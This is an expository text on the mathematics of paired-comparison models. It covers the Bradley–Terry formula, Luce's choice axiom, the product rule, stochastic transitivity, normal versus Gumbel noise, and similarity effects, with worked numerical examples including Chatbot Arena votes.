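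Checking triples is not enough when some pairs have not been compared. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a, each at odds of 2 to 1, and nobody has compared a with c or b with d. There are no triples to check, because every set of three options includes a pair that has not been compared. Yet the odds around the loop multiply to 16 instead of 1, so no strengths can reproduce them. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with six options in which the odds multiply to 1 around every triangle but not around the loop through all six.

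As Xing (2026) states in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, the condition that works for any connected graph is that the log-odds add to zero around every closed loop. To see why this is sufficient, we give one option a score of 0 and move outward along the lines. At each step, we add the neighbour's log-odds over the current option to the current option's score, which gives the neighbour's score. Any two routes to the same option give it the same score, because otherwise they would together form a loop with a non-zero sum.

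Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues choose which loops to check by finding any loop, writing it down, deleting one of its lines and repeating until no loops remain. Checking the loops on this list is enough. Their number equals the number of compared pairs minus the number of options, plus the number of separate groups in the graph. For the square of four options, this is 4 − 4 + 1 = 1. If someone also compares a with c, the square splits into two triangles, the count rises to 2, and checking the two triangles is enough.

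The difference can be large in practice. Xing analyses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The part of the record he uses covers 32 models and 74 pairs, so it imposes 43 conditions, whereas a complete record for 32 models would impose 465. A good fit to these votes would be weaker evidence for the formula than the same fit to a complete record.

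### Pairs and larger menus

The product rule applies only to choices from pairs. In the earlier example where the café customer's shares on the full menu were 50%, 40% and 10%, she obeyed the product rule but violated the choice axiom.

The choice axiom implies the product rule. On the menu of all three drinks, the odds of coffee over tea times the odds of tea over milk equal the odds of coffee over milk, because the probability of tea cancels. If the constant-ratio rule holds, the odds on each pair are the same as on this menu, so they multiply too. An experimenter who finds a clear failure of the product rule has therefore shown that the chooser would violate the choice axiom on some menu, even if nobody offered a menu of three. Finding that the product rule holds for pairs doesn't show that the axiom holds for larger menus.

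Luce's formula on larger menus requires the constant-ratio rule as well as the product rule. Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues (2025) show that, for a record that includes every pair and any collection of larger menus, Luce's formula fits the whole record if and only if both rules hold. The product rule provides strengths that fit the pairs, and the constant-ratio rule ensures that the same strengths apply on each larger menu.

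If one option appears on every menu, such as "buy nothing" in a study of shoppers, the constant-ratio rule is enough by itself, because each option's odds against the common option can serve as its strength. Every pair in such a record includes the common option, so the pairs form a star, like the champion's games, and add no further conditions.

### Reasons for the rule other than Luce's

Good began from the intuition that if team b is more likely to beat c than to beat d, then any other team a should also be more likely to beat c than d. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that multiplying odds is perhaps the simplest way to guarantee this. The simplest version of Thurstone's model also guarantees it, but violates the product rule. Good's argument therefore supports some kind of common scale more than it supports the particular one that the product rule implies.

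Hamilton and colleagues also report a 1983 argument by Thomas Jech about two teams, a and c, that have never met but have a common opponent, b. If a beats b and b beats c, we count this as a win for a over c. If a loses to b and b loses to c, we count a win for c. Otherwise we reserve judgement. If a, b and c have strengths 6, 3 and 1, the first outcome has probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 and the second has probability 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The odds among the counted outcomes are therefore 6 to 1 in favour of a, as the product rule requires.

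Jech claimed that this was the only correct way to compare teams in an incomplete tournament. Hamilton and colleagues call the claim "a little bold". The argument gives a sensible way to use indirect evidence when there is no direct evidence. But if a and c did play each other, their results need not agree with the indirect estimate, because one team's style of play might work unusually well against the other.

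The same equation has a stronger justification in currency markets. Jiang and colleagues point out that exchange rates are consistent with a single set of prices when converting a into b and then b into c gives the same amount as converting a into c directly. If it doesn't, traders can make money by exchanging currencies around the loop, and their trades tend to remove the discrepancy. No comparable pressure acts on choices or games. Bets that a beats b and that b beats c don't combine into a bet that a beats c, so the odds of the three contests can violate the product rule indefinitely.

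In probability theory, the cycle form of the rule is Kolmogorov's criterion for a reversible Markov chain. A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. For example, if the winner of each game of pool in a pub keeps the table and plays a randomly chosen opponent, the player who holds the table is the state of a Markov chain. The chain is reversible if, for every two players a and b, the table passes from a to b as often as from b to a in the long run. A list of successive table-holders then has the same statistical pattern read backwards as forwards.

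For players with strengths of 6, 3 and 1, the long-run shares of time at the table are 60%, 30% and 10%. The strongest player loses the table to the second in 0.6 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 10% of games, where the 1/2 is the chance of drawing that opponent. The second loses it to the strongest in 0.3 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 10% of games. If the product rule failed, the table would tend to pass around the three players in one direction. This equivalence gives strengths a concrete meaning as shares of time, but it is not evidence that real choices obey the rule.

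A different reason comes from the common practice of ranking competitors by their number of wins. Statisticians call a summary of the data sufficient if the rest of the data adds no information about the unknown quantities. In 1963, Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber showed that win totals are sufficient for the strengths only if the product rule holds.

Hamilton and colleagues take a record in which a beat b, b beat c and c beat a, and swap it for one with these three results reversed. Each option loses one win and gains another, so all the win totals stay the same. If the totals are sufficient, the two records carry the same information about the strengths, so the ratio of their probabilities can't depend on the strengths. When the three options are equally strong, each cycle has probability 1/8 and the ratio is 1, so it must be 1 for all strengths. Since the rest of the record is unchanged,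 the two cycles are always equally likely, which is what the product rule states.

The converse follows from the formula. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of a full sequence of results is the product of the winners' strengths, one for each comparison, divided by the product of v(a) + v(b) over every comparison of a and b. For a fixed schedule, this probability depends on the results only through each option's total number of wins.

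The made-up record used earlier to explain fitting illustrates the drawback. In it, a beat b 30–10, b beat c 30–10, and a and c tied 20–20. Reversing ten cycles gives a record in which a and b tie 20–20, b and c tie 20–20, and a beats c 30–10. Each item has the same win total in both records, so the model gives it the same score in both, even though a seems much better than b in the first record and no better in the second.

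Bühlmann and Huber's result is therefore a good reason to use the formula if we have already decided that only the number of wins should count, as the organiser of a league might. It doesn't show whether the details of who beat whom are uninformative. If cycles in one direction are more common than their reverse, win totals omit real information about the options.

### Splitting log-odds into a score part and a cyclic part

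When the product rule fails for three options, the cycle sum is a natural measure of the size of the failure. For larger records, Jiang and colleagues split the log-odds into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic remainder. They find the scores whose differences fit the observed log-odds with the smallest sum of squared errors, optionally giving more weight to pairs with more comparisons. The errors left over form the cyclic remainder. The method applies the Hodge decomposition, a theorem from geometry and topology that here reduces to ordinary least squares.

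If every pair has the same weight and none is missing, an option's score is the average of its log-odds against all the options, counting 0 for itself. In the made-up record, the log-odds are 1.10 for a over b, 1.10 for b over c and 0 for c over a. The scores are therefore (1.10 + 0)/3 = 0.37 for a, (−1.10 + 1.10)/3 = 0 for b and −0.37 for c.

| Pair | Observed log-odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
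|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1.10 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| b over c | 1.10 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| c over a | 0 | −0.73 | 0.73 |

The score part adds to zero around the triangle, apart from rounding. The cycle sum is 2.20, and the cyclic part divides it equally among the three pairs. The squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the original log-odds: 0.80 + 1.61 = 2.41. Two thirds of the total is therefore cyclic, and no set of scores can represent it. (The maximum-likelihood scores for the same record were 0.34, 0 and −0.34. They differ slightly because maximum likelihood fits the probabilities instead of the log-odds.)

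Jiang and colleagues treat the size of the remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. In the orderly example with probabilities of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.8, the cyclic share is only 5%. But this share depends on how far apart the options are and on the size of the violation. If we add a very weak option to a record, its large log-odds increase the score part and shrink the cyclic share, even though the original triangle is as inconsistent as before, so it is safer to look at the cycle sums too.

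The split tests the Bradley–Terry formula only when applied to log-odds. Jiang and colleagues also allow other measures of preference, such as the difference between the two options' shares of the vote. For the café customer, these differences are 0.33 for coffee over tea, 0.50 for tea over milk and 0.71 for coffee over milk. The first two add to 0.83 rather than 0.71, so this measure produces a cyclic part even though her choices obey the product rule exactly.

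When pairs are missing, the cyclic part divides further into two components. One comes from inconsistent triangles. The other, which Jiang and colleagues call harmonic, sums to zero around every triangle but not around some longer loops. In the square where each option beats the next at 2 to 1, all four scores are equal and the log-odds are entirely harmonic.

Jiang and colleagues suggest, "loosely speaking", that if most of the inconsistency lies in triangles, we can distrust the order of neighbouring options and still trust the order of distant ones. For example, diners might disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. This interpretation needs care because if a record includes every pair, the harmonic component is always zero and all the inconsistency lies in triangles. Some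 of those triangles may well join the top of the ranking to the bottom.

Sampling error also produces a cyclic part, even when the formula is true. With 40 comparisons per pair, the standard error of the cycle sum in the made-up record is about 0.61, so a sum of 2.20 is too large to attribute to chance. With four comparisons per pair and the same proportions, the standard error would be about 1.9, and the same sum could easily be due to chance. A pair in which one option won every time has infinite observed log-odds, which Xing avoids by adding half a win to each side. To judge a whole record, he simulates votes from the fitted Bradley–Terry model and compares their cyclic share with the observed share. In the Chatbot Arena votes, the observed share is larger than sampling error would normally produce.

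## Strong stochastic transitivity, normal noise and the product rule compared

The product rule determines p(a,c) exactly from p(a,b) and p(b,c). Many people who think that options can be ranked would claim only that if a usually beats b and b usually beats c, then a usually beats c, perhaps by a wider margin. Such conditions, known as stochastic transitivity, restrict p(a,c) to a range.

### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

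Suppose that p(a,b) and p(b,c) are both at least 1/2. There are three standard conditions on p(a,c), each of which has to hold for every three options:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: p(a,c) is at least 1/2.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: p(a,c) is at least the smaller of p(a,b) and p(b,c).
- Strong stochastic transitivity: p(a,c) is at least the larger of p(a,b) and p(b,c).

For example, if p(a,b) is 0.6 and p(b,c) is 0.8, a value of 0.7 for p(a,c) satisfies the moderate condition but violates the strong one.

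Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, state the strong condition in an equivalent form that is easier to picture. If a beats b at least half the time, then a does at least as well as b against every other option. The condition fails if a tennis player usually beats a rival but has a worse record than that rival against some third player.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that a violation of even the weak condition does not prove that someone's preferences are cyclic. Suppose a third of a population ranks the options a, b, c from best to worst, a third ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b. Everyone has a clear ranking, yet two thirds prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. One person whose mood shifted among these rankings equally often would choose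 in the same proportions. After re-examining Tversky's 1969 data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, Regenwetter and colleagues argue that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences is lacking.

The product rule implies strong stochastic transitivity. If p(a,b) and p(b,c) are both at least 1/2, the odds of a over b and of b over c are both at least 1, so their product is at least the larger of the two. By the product rule, this product is the odds of a over c. Since higher odds mean a higher probability, p(a,c) is at least the larger of p(a,b) and p(b,c).

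Strong stochastic transitivity does not imply the product rule. If p(a,b) and p(b,c) are both 0.6, strong stochastic transitivity requires only that p(a,c) be at least 0.6. The product rule requires the odds of choosing a over c to be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so p(a,c) must be 9/13, or about 0.69.

If the three pair probabilities for a triple are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a quarter of triples are cyclic, so the weak condition holds for the other three quarters. In those, the pair made up of the top and bottom options is equally likely to have the smallest, middle or largest of the three winning probabilities. The moderate condition therefore holds for half of all triples and the strong condition for a quarter. The product rule holds with probability zero. Passing a test of strong transitivity is some evidence that the options are ordered, but very little evidence about whether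 the odds multiply.

### Order, a single scale and the logistic link

| Condition | Value of p(a,c) if p(a,b) = 0.6 and p(b,c) = 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 0.5 |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least 0.6 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 0.8 |
| One score per option, with some increasing link | more than 0.8 |
| Equal, independent normal noise (Thurstone's Case V) | 0.863 |
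| Bradley–Terry model | 0.857 |

People who defend the Bradley–Terry model often fail to distinguish three claims that are listed separately in the table. The first is that the options are ordered consistently, as the transitivity conditions require. The second is that one score per option is enough to predict every pair through some link, a function that turns a score gap into a probability and always gives larger probabilities for larger gaps. The third is that this link is logistic. The earlier example with probabilities of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.8 satisfies the first two claims but violates the third.

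For three options, strong transitivity is almost equivalent to the existence of scores whose gaps are in the same order as the probabilities. Davidson and Marschak state that it is both necessary and sufficient for such scores, but there is one small exception. If p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(a,c) are all 0.6, strong transitivity holds. But a beats b and c equally often, so b and c would need the same score, and b would then beat c only half the time. The table therefore has "more than 0.8" in one row and "at least 0.8" in the row above.

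With four options the two claims separate. Suppose the probabilities are as follows:

| Pair | Probability that the first option wins |
|---|---|
| a and b | 0.70 |
| b and c | 0.60 |
| c and d | 0.60 |
| a and c | 0.75 |
| b and d | 0.80 |
| a and d | 0.90 |

Every triple satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. If the items had scores, the gap between a and b would be larger than the gap between c and d, because a beats b 70% of the time and c beats d only 60% of the time. Adding the gap between b and c to both would make the gap between a and c larger than the gap between b and d. But a beats c only 75% of the time, while b beats d 80% of the time, so no scores can produce these probabilities, whatever the link function.

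Davidson and Marschak call the requirement that fails here the quadruple condition: if p(a,b) is at least p(c,d), then p(a,c) is at least p(b,d). They proved that scores must exist if the condition holds and the options are so finely graded that, among other things, there is always one halfway between any two others. For a short list of options, the condition is still necessary, but a full test can require further inequalities. Their own experiment tested only triples of wagers. A failure there would count against a single scale, but a pass would be only limited evidence for one.

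A composition rule is a formula that gives p(a,c) from p(a,b) and p(b,c) alone. Latta (1979), in *Composition Rules for Probabilities from Paired Comparisons*, showed that every composition rule that obeys certain basic axioms is the rule of some model with one score per option and a fixed link. This suggests a way to test such models without choosing a link, by checking whether different triples with the same p(a,b) and p(b,c), say 0.6 and 0.8, also have the same p(a,c). If p(a,c) is 0.82 in one triple and 0.95 in another, both triples satisfy strong transitivity, but no single link fits them both.

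### Normal noise and Thurstone's Case V

In Case V, the simplest version of Thurstone's theory, each impression is the option's score plus normal noise with the same spread for every option, and the higher impression wins. If the noises are also independent, the difference between two of them is normal too, with a standard deviation √2 times as large. Then

p(a,b) = Φ((u(a) − u(b)) / (σ√2)),

where u is Thurstone's score, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

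To find p(a,c), we convert each probability to a score gap, add the gaps and convert the sum back to a probability. With normal noise, if we measure gaps in standard deviations of the difference, 0.6 corresponds to a gap of 0.253 and 0.8 to a gap of 0.842. Their sum is 1.095, and Φ(1.095) is 0.863. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gaps are log-odds, so adding them is the same as multiplying the odds. Odds of 1.5 and 4 give odds of 6, which is a probability of 6/7.

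Case V doesn't require independent noise. Yellott shows that if the noises of every two options have the same positive correlation, the model makes the same predictions as one with independent noise and rescaled scores. The shared part of the noise raises or lowers all the impressions together, so it never affects which is highest. Correlations that differ from pair to pair, as they may when some options are near-copies, do change the predictions.

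Thurstone chose the normal curve provisionally, because it gave scores that agreed closely with his data, and he suggested trying triangular and other shapes. Triangular noise has a largest and a smallest possible value, so an option with a big enough lead would be certain to win, which the Bradley–Terry formula does not allow.

### Gumbel noise and the logistic link

The noise that does lead to the formula has the Gumbel distribution, which is the double exponential distribution from Yellott's argument about extra servings. The probability that a Gumbel noise is below x is exp(−e^(−x)). The distribution has a longer tail on the high side.

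Suppose each option's impression is its score plus independent Gumbel noise. Option b's impression is below x when its noise is below x − s(b), and since v(b) is e^(s(b)), this has probability

exp(−e^(−(x − s(b)))) = exp(−v(b)e^(−x)).

The same formula holds for a. Differentiating it gives the density of a's impression at x, which is v(a)e^(−x) · exp(−v(a)e^(−x)).

For a to win with an impression of x, b's impression has to be below x. We therefore multiply a's density by b's probability and add up over all values of x:

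p(a,b) = ∫ v(a)e^(−x) · exp(−(v(a) + v(b))e^(−x)) dx.

Now let y = e^(−x). As x runs over all real numbers, y runs over all positive numbers, and the integral becomes

p(a,b) = ∫ v(a) · exp(−(v(a) + v(b))y) dy = v(a) / (v(a) + v(b)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, and writing it in terms of scores gives the logistic link. Each extra rival on a larger menu adds one more factor, so the denominator becomes the sum of all the strengths on the menu. Independent Gumbel noise therefore gives Luce's formula for every menu. Yellott credits this result to Holman and Marley, whose work Luce and Suppes cited in 1965.

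Hamilton and colleagues describe Thompson and Singh's 1967 suggestion for why noise might have this shape. It assumes that many small independent stimuli lie behind each impression. If the impression is their average, it is approximately normal, which leads to Thurstone's Case V. If the impression is the largest of them, it is approximately Gumbel for several common kinds of stimulus, which leads to the Bradley–Terry model. Someone who judges an essay by its overall quality would then be closer to Thurstone's model, and someone who judges it by its best passage would be closer to Luce's. This explanation depends on stimuli that nobody observes in a paired comparison.

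### When Gumbel noise is the only possibility

Yellott asked whether any other noise would give the same result. He considered models in which each option's noise is drawn independently from the same distribution. He also assumed that the difference between two noises has a continuous distribution function that is strictly increasing over the whole number line, so that no option is ever certain to win and a wider score gap always raises the higher-scoring option's probability of winning. He counted such a model as equivalent to the choice axiom if, when the scores can take any values, it produces exactly the choice probabilities that the axiom allows.

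Adams and Messick showed in 1957 that, for pairs, a model of this kind is equivalent to the choice axiom if and only if the difference between the two noises has a logistic distribution. This condition does not determine the distribution of the noise itself. The difference is logistic for Gumbel noise, but also for its mirror image, which has the long tail on the low side. Reversing the sign of both noises only reverses the sign of their difference, and the logistic distribution is symmetric.

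In 1964 R. G. Laha constructed another noise distribution, neither Gumbel nor its mirror image, for which the difference between two independent draws is also logistic. This shows that we can't identify the noise distribution from paired comparisons, even if we know every choice probability exactly. The formula for Laha's distribution fills at least a page, and Yellott remarks that nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on it.

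Yellott's theorem covers experiments that have three or more options and offer every menu of at least two of them. In these experiments, a Thurstone model with independent, identically distributed noise is equivalent to the choice axiom if and only if the noise is Gumbel, whatever its centre and spread.

The café example shows what a menu of three adds. With strengths of 6, 3 and 1, Gumbel noise and its mirror image give the same probabilities for every pair of drinks. On the full menu they differ:

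| Drink | Gumbel noise | Mirror-image noise |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 60.0% | 63.5% |
| Tea | 30.0% | 30.6% |
| Milk | 10.0% | 6.0% |

With mirror-image noise, the odds of tea over milk are 3 to 1 when only those two are available and about 5 to 1 when coffee is too, which violates the constant-ratio rule. Tea and milk take first place in the same ratios in the earlier rankings that the customer built from the worst up, because choosing the worst option by the Luce formula is the same as giving every impression mirror-image noise and picking the lowest.

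The theorem assumes that the noise in each impression is independent of the noise in the others. If we add the same random amount to every impression, no choice changes, but the noise is no longer independent and may no longer be Gumbel. The theorem also concerns everything a model predicts for all possible scores, so one set of data that fits Luce's formula doesn't show that a person's impressions have Gumbel noise. It doesn't even show that the person forms impressions, since the choice axiom gives the same formula without them.

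For other kinds of noise, even menus of three may not be enough to determine the shape of its distribution. Yellott conjectured in 1977 that two noise distributions could give the same choice probabilities in every three-option experiment only if they had the same shape. In *On a functional equation related to Thurstone models* (1978), he disproved this with two rippled distributions of different shapes that give the same probabilities in all such experiments. The result for the choice axiom still stands, because its proof uses a property of the Gumbel distribution that the rippled distributions lack.

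Normal noise is an exception, because Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if the sum of two independent variables is normal, so is each of them. The same follows for a difference. So if exact pair probabilities fit Case V, the noise must be normal, provided that it is independent and has the same distribution for every option. Thurstone seems to have assumed this in 1927, nine years before the proof.

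### Telling the normal and logistic links apart

Different noise distributions can share a link, but the normal and logistic links differ, so exact pair probabilities would distinguish them, though real data often don't. If we count one standard deviation of the difference on the normal scale as 1.7 units of log-odds, the two curves never differ by more than about 0.01. A table in Luce's 1959 book shows that the two models make almost identical predictions for pairs.

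A good fit to paired comparisons can be weak evidence for a model, as a third model illustrates. In 1969 the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed that each option has a threshold, lower for better options, and that an animal's level of excitation varies at random. If the excitation is above only one threshold, the animal chooses that option. If it is above both, the animal picks either with equal probability, and if it is below both, the process starts again. When p(a,b) and p(b,c) are at least 1/2, this model gives p(a,c) = 1 − 2 · p(b,a) · p(c,b). Dawkins reported a large amount of paired-comparison data, and Yellott notes that this model, Case V and the choice axiom all fit it very well.

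Dawkins's model predicts that the probability of choosing the worst of three options is two thirds of its probability against the best alone, however good the middle option is. Yellott considers this too strong to be generally true, so the model's success with pairs was poor evidence for its mechanism.

We can compare the three models by applying the same probability twice, first to a over b and then to b over c:

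| p(a,b) and p(b,c) | p(a,c), Dawkins | p(a,c), Bradley–Terry | p(a,c), Case V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.680 | 0.692 | 0.694 |
| 0.70 | 0.820 | 0.845 | 0.853 |
| 0.80 | 0.920 | 0.941 | 0.954 |
| 0.90 | 0.980 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| 0.95 | 0.9950 | 0.9972 | 0.9995 |

Latta calls one model more extreme than another when its composition rule gives probabilities further from 1/2. Models whose link comes from a short-tailed distribution tend to be more extreme. Latta proved that Thurstone's model, which uses the normal distribution, is more extreme than the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the longer-tailed logistic distribution. Each extra unit of score gap multiplies the odds by the same factor under the logistic link, but by a growing factor under the normal link, so upsets become rare much faster under the normal link.

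The Bradley–Terry and Case V columns never differ by much in absolute terms, but the relative difference in upset rates can be large. If a beats b and b beats c, each 90% of the time, c should beat a once in 82 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and about once in 190 under Case V. At 95%, c should beat a once in 362 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and about once in 2,000 under Case V.

Such differences take a lot of data to detect. If both starting probabilities are 0.6, each pair needs roughly a million comparisons before the two predictions for a single triple differ by two standard errors of the cycle sum. The number falls to roughly 2,000 at 0.8 and 1,000 at 0.9. A record with many triples needs fewer comparisons per pair, but only if some of the triples are lopsided. Organisers of sports leagues and designers of experiments often avoid lopsided pairs because the results are too predictable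 to be interesting.

*A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* (Stern, 1990) describes a family of models between Bradley–Terry and Thurstone. Each comparison is a contest in which both sides score points at random, each at its own steady rate, and the first to reach r points wins. With r = 1, the first point decides the contest, and a side's chance of scoring it is its rate divided by the sum of the two rates, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. As r grows, the model approaches Thurstone's. If A beats B with probability 0.9 and B beats C with probability 0.9, the model with r = 2 gives A a probability of 0.991 of beating C, between the logistic 0.988 and the normal 0.995. A football match and a long tennis match could therefore have different link functions, even if one score per player predicted the results of both.

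The links differ most at extreme probabilities, but a few careless answers can hide the difference there. Suppose that a rater follows Case V except on 1.6% of trials, when they aren't paying attention and answer at random. If a beats b and b beats c in 90% of this rater's answers, a will beat c in 98.8% of them, the same percentage that the Bradley–Terry model predicts for a rater who always pays attention.

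## Thought experiments and laboratory tests with similar options

Normal and logistic noise make nearly the same predictions for most pairs, so distinguishing them takes a lot of data. Similar options cause larger failures of Luce's axiom. Debreu's example of three recordings violates the constant-ratio rule, although its pair probabilities fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. An example about trips to Paris and Rome violates the product rule.

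### Two recordings of Beethoven and one of Debussy

Debreu published his example in 1960, in a review of Luce's book. A listener can choose to hear a recording of Debussy's string quartet or one of two recordings of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony, by the same orchestra under different conductors. The listener picks Debussy with probability 3/5 when the alternative is either one of the Beethoven recordings, and picks each Beethoven recording with probability 1/2 when choosing between those two.

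These probabilities obey the product rule, since the odds of Debussy over the first Beethoven (3/2) times the odds of the first Beethoven over the second (1) equal the odds of Debussy over the second (3/2). Strengths of 3 for Debussy and 2 for each Beethoven reproduce all three pairwise probabilities. On the full menu, Luce's formula then gives Debussy a probability of 3/(3 + 2 + 2) = 3/7. A listener who prefers Debussy when there is one recording of the symphony would therefore choose Beethoven more often than not when there are two.

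Debreu thought this implausible. If the listener decides between the two pieces of music, the probability of choosing Debussy stays at 3/5 and each Beethoven recording has probability 1/5. The odds of Debussy over either Beethoven recording then rise from 1.5 to 3 when the other is added, which violates the constant-ratio rule.

Nobody could discover this from the pairs, however many times the listener chose. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that, for three or more options in Thurstone's model with correlated normal noise, infinitely many combinations of scores and correlations give exactly the same pair probabilities. In the simplest case, all the scores are equal and every pair probability is 1/2, whatever the correlations are. Choices of the best of three options do determine the scores and correlations, apart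 from an arbitrary zero point and unit.

Most later writers retell the example with buses. A commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a blue bus, and then a red bus is added that differs only in colour. Luce's formula gives each option 1/3, so the probability of driving falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The intuitive answer is 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) use two buses and a train, and suppose that the traveller picks each option half the time from every pair. The odds in every pair are then 1, so the product rule holds here too.

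Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) reverse the preference in the musical example in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, a review of experiments on choice. Their listener prefers Beethoven to Debussy when there is one recording of the Beethoven symphony, but picks Debussy more often than either Beethoven recording when there are two. For example, he might pick Beethoven over Debussy 55% of the time when there is one recording of each, then split that 55% equally between the two Beethoven recordings when a second is added, leaving Debussy as the most frequent choice at 45%.

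The change makes the example more damaging, because Beethoven now leads Debussy on one menu and trails it on another. This can't happen in any model where each option has one score that doesn't depend on the menu and higher scores mean higher probabilities, whatever the link function. With Debreu's numbers, Debussy leads each Beethoven recording on every menu, and only the size of the lead changes. Both versions are called the similarity effect, and McCausland complains in *Illustrated Guide to Context Effects* that conflicting definitions are common in research on such effects.

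### Merging or grouping the similar options

One reply is that Debreu described the options badly. If the listener is choosing between pieces of music, "Beethoven's Eighth" is a single option, and the second recording does not add another. The formula then correctly gives Debussy a probability of 3/5.

Merging similar options works for buses that differ only in colour. It is less convincing for recordings under two conductors, since a collector may care a great deal about the difference. Most similar options are neither identical nor completely distinct, so we have to decide which ones to merge before seeing the choices. Otherwise we can explain away almost any failure of the constant-ratio rule, and the axiom predicts almost nothing. Gul and colleagues make the approach more systematic by applying Luce's formula to the attributes of options rather than to the options themselves.

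Economists usually group similar options instead of merging them. Their name for Luce's formula, written in terms of scores, is the multinomial logit. In 1978, Daniel McFadden generalised it to a family of models that includes the nested logit, in which a person in effect chooses a group and then an option within it. Each group has a number λ between 0 and 1 that measures how dissimilar its members are. The strength of a group G is

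V(G) = (sum of v(a)^(1/λ) over all a in G)^λ.

Groups compete in proportion to V, and options within a group compete in proportion to v^(1/λ). Luce's formula therefore applies at both steps. A group with one member has that member's own strength. If we put the two Beethovens in one group, with strengths of 2 each, the group's strength is 2 · 2^λ, which gives the following probabilities on the full menu:

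| λ for the Beethoven group | Debussy | Each Beethoven |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Luce's formula) | 0.429 | 0.286 |
| 0.5 | 0.515 | 0.243 |
| close to 0 | 0.600 | 0.200 |

The last row matches Debreu's intuition. In the nested logit, the odds between two options in the same group are the same on every menu, but the odds between options in different groups can change when either group gains or loses a member. The model therefore uses Luce's formula at each step but does not assume the axiom for the choice as a whole.

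Rieskamp and colleagues call such models rather ad hoc. The researcher chooses the groups, and without a way to assign options to groups in advance, the model can't predict what will happen when a new option is added. It also doesn't explain why similar options compete more closely with each other.

### The same trip plus a dollar

The nested logit also changes the predictions for pairs, because the odds between two options in one group are (v(a)/v(b))^(1/λ) instead of v(a)/v(b). This makes no difference in Debreu's example, where the two Beethoven recordings are equally good, but it matters when one near-copy is slightly better than another.

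Suppose that someone choosing between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome would pick each half the time. Hardly anyone would refuse an extra dollar, so the probability of choosing Paris plus a dollar over Paris alone might be 0.99. But a dollar hardly affects the choice between Paris and Rome, so the probability of choosing Paris plus a dollar over Rome is still about 0.505. Tversky used this example in 1972, and writers usually credit the idea behind it to the statistician Leonard Savage.

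The product rule requires the odds of choosing Paris plus a dollar over Rome to be 99 × 1 = 99, or a probability of 0.99. The actual odds are about 1.02. Unlike the example with the recordings, this one needs only paired choices. It also violates strong stochastic transitivity, which would require a probability of at least 0.99, so a model that replaced the logistic link with another one would also fail.

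Merging the two trips to Paris into one option doesn't help either, because the model then can't represent the near-certain choice between them. The nested logit can. Suppose the strengths are 1.02 for Paris plus a dollar and 1 for each of the others, and the two Paris trips form a group with λ of about 0.004. Paris plus a dollar is then chosen over Paris alone with probability 0.99 and over Rome with probability 0.505. However, the strengths alone no longer determine the pair probabilities.

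### Elimination by aspects

Tversky's theory of elimination by aspects, from the same year, explains both examples by how people attend to features. Each option is a set of features, which he called aspects, and each feature has a positive weight. The chooser picks a feature with probability proportional to its weight and drops every option that lacks it. The chooser repeats this until one option is left or the remaining options all have the same features.

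In a pair, a feature that both options have eliminates neither, so shared features cancel. If x′ is the total weight of the features that only x has, and y′ the total weight of those that only y has, then

p(x,y) = x′ / (x′ + y′).

Frank Restle had proposed this formula for pairs in 1961. If no two options share a feature, it reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula, with each option's strength equal to the total weight of its features. The two trips to Paris differ only by the dollar, so under the theory everyone chooses the trip that includes it, however small its weight. When either trip is compared with Rome, all the features of Paris count, and the dollar adds almost nothing.

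For a less extreme case, let x and y share features with a weight of 8. In addition, x has unique features with a weight of 2 and y has unique features with a weight of 1. A third option, z, shares nothing with either and has a total weight of 10. Then

- x beats y with probability 2/(2 + 1) = 0.667;
- x beats z with probability 10/(10 + 10) = 0.5;
- z beats y with probability 10/(10 + 9) = 0.526.

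The product rule predicts that the odds of x over y are 1 × 10/9, a probability of 0.526. The direct comparison gives odds of 2, a probability of 0.667. People choose x over y more often than the comparisons with z would suggest, because the 8 units that x and y share affect the choice when either is compared with z but not when they are compared with each other.

The same example shows how erratic strong stochastic transitivity is as a test for similarity. With z at 10, the condition fails. Since z ties with x, and x beats y with probability 0.667, z ought to beat y at least that often, but it does so with probability only 0.526. If we lower the weight of z slightly, to 9.5, the condition holds, because z now falls between x and y. Other weights give a mixture of passes and failures:

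| Weight of z | p(x,z) | p(z,y) | p(x,y), direct | p(x,y), product rule | Strong transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.714 | 0.308 | 0.667 | 0.526 | holds |
| 8 | 0.556 | 0.471 | 0.667 | 0.526 | fails |
| 9.5 | 0.513 | 0.514 | 0.667 | 0.526 | holds |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.667 | 0.526 | fails |
| 12 | 0.455 | 0.571 | 0.667 | 0.526 | fails |
| 20 | 0.333 | 0.690 | 0.667 | 0.526 | holds |

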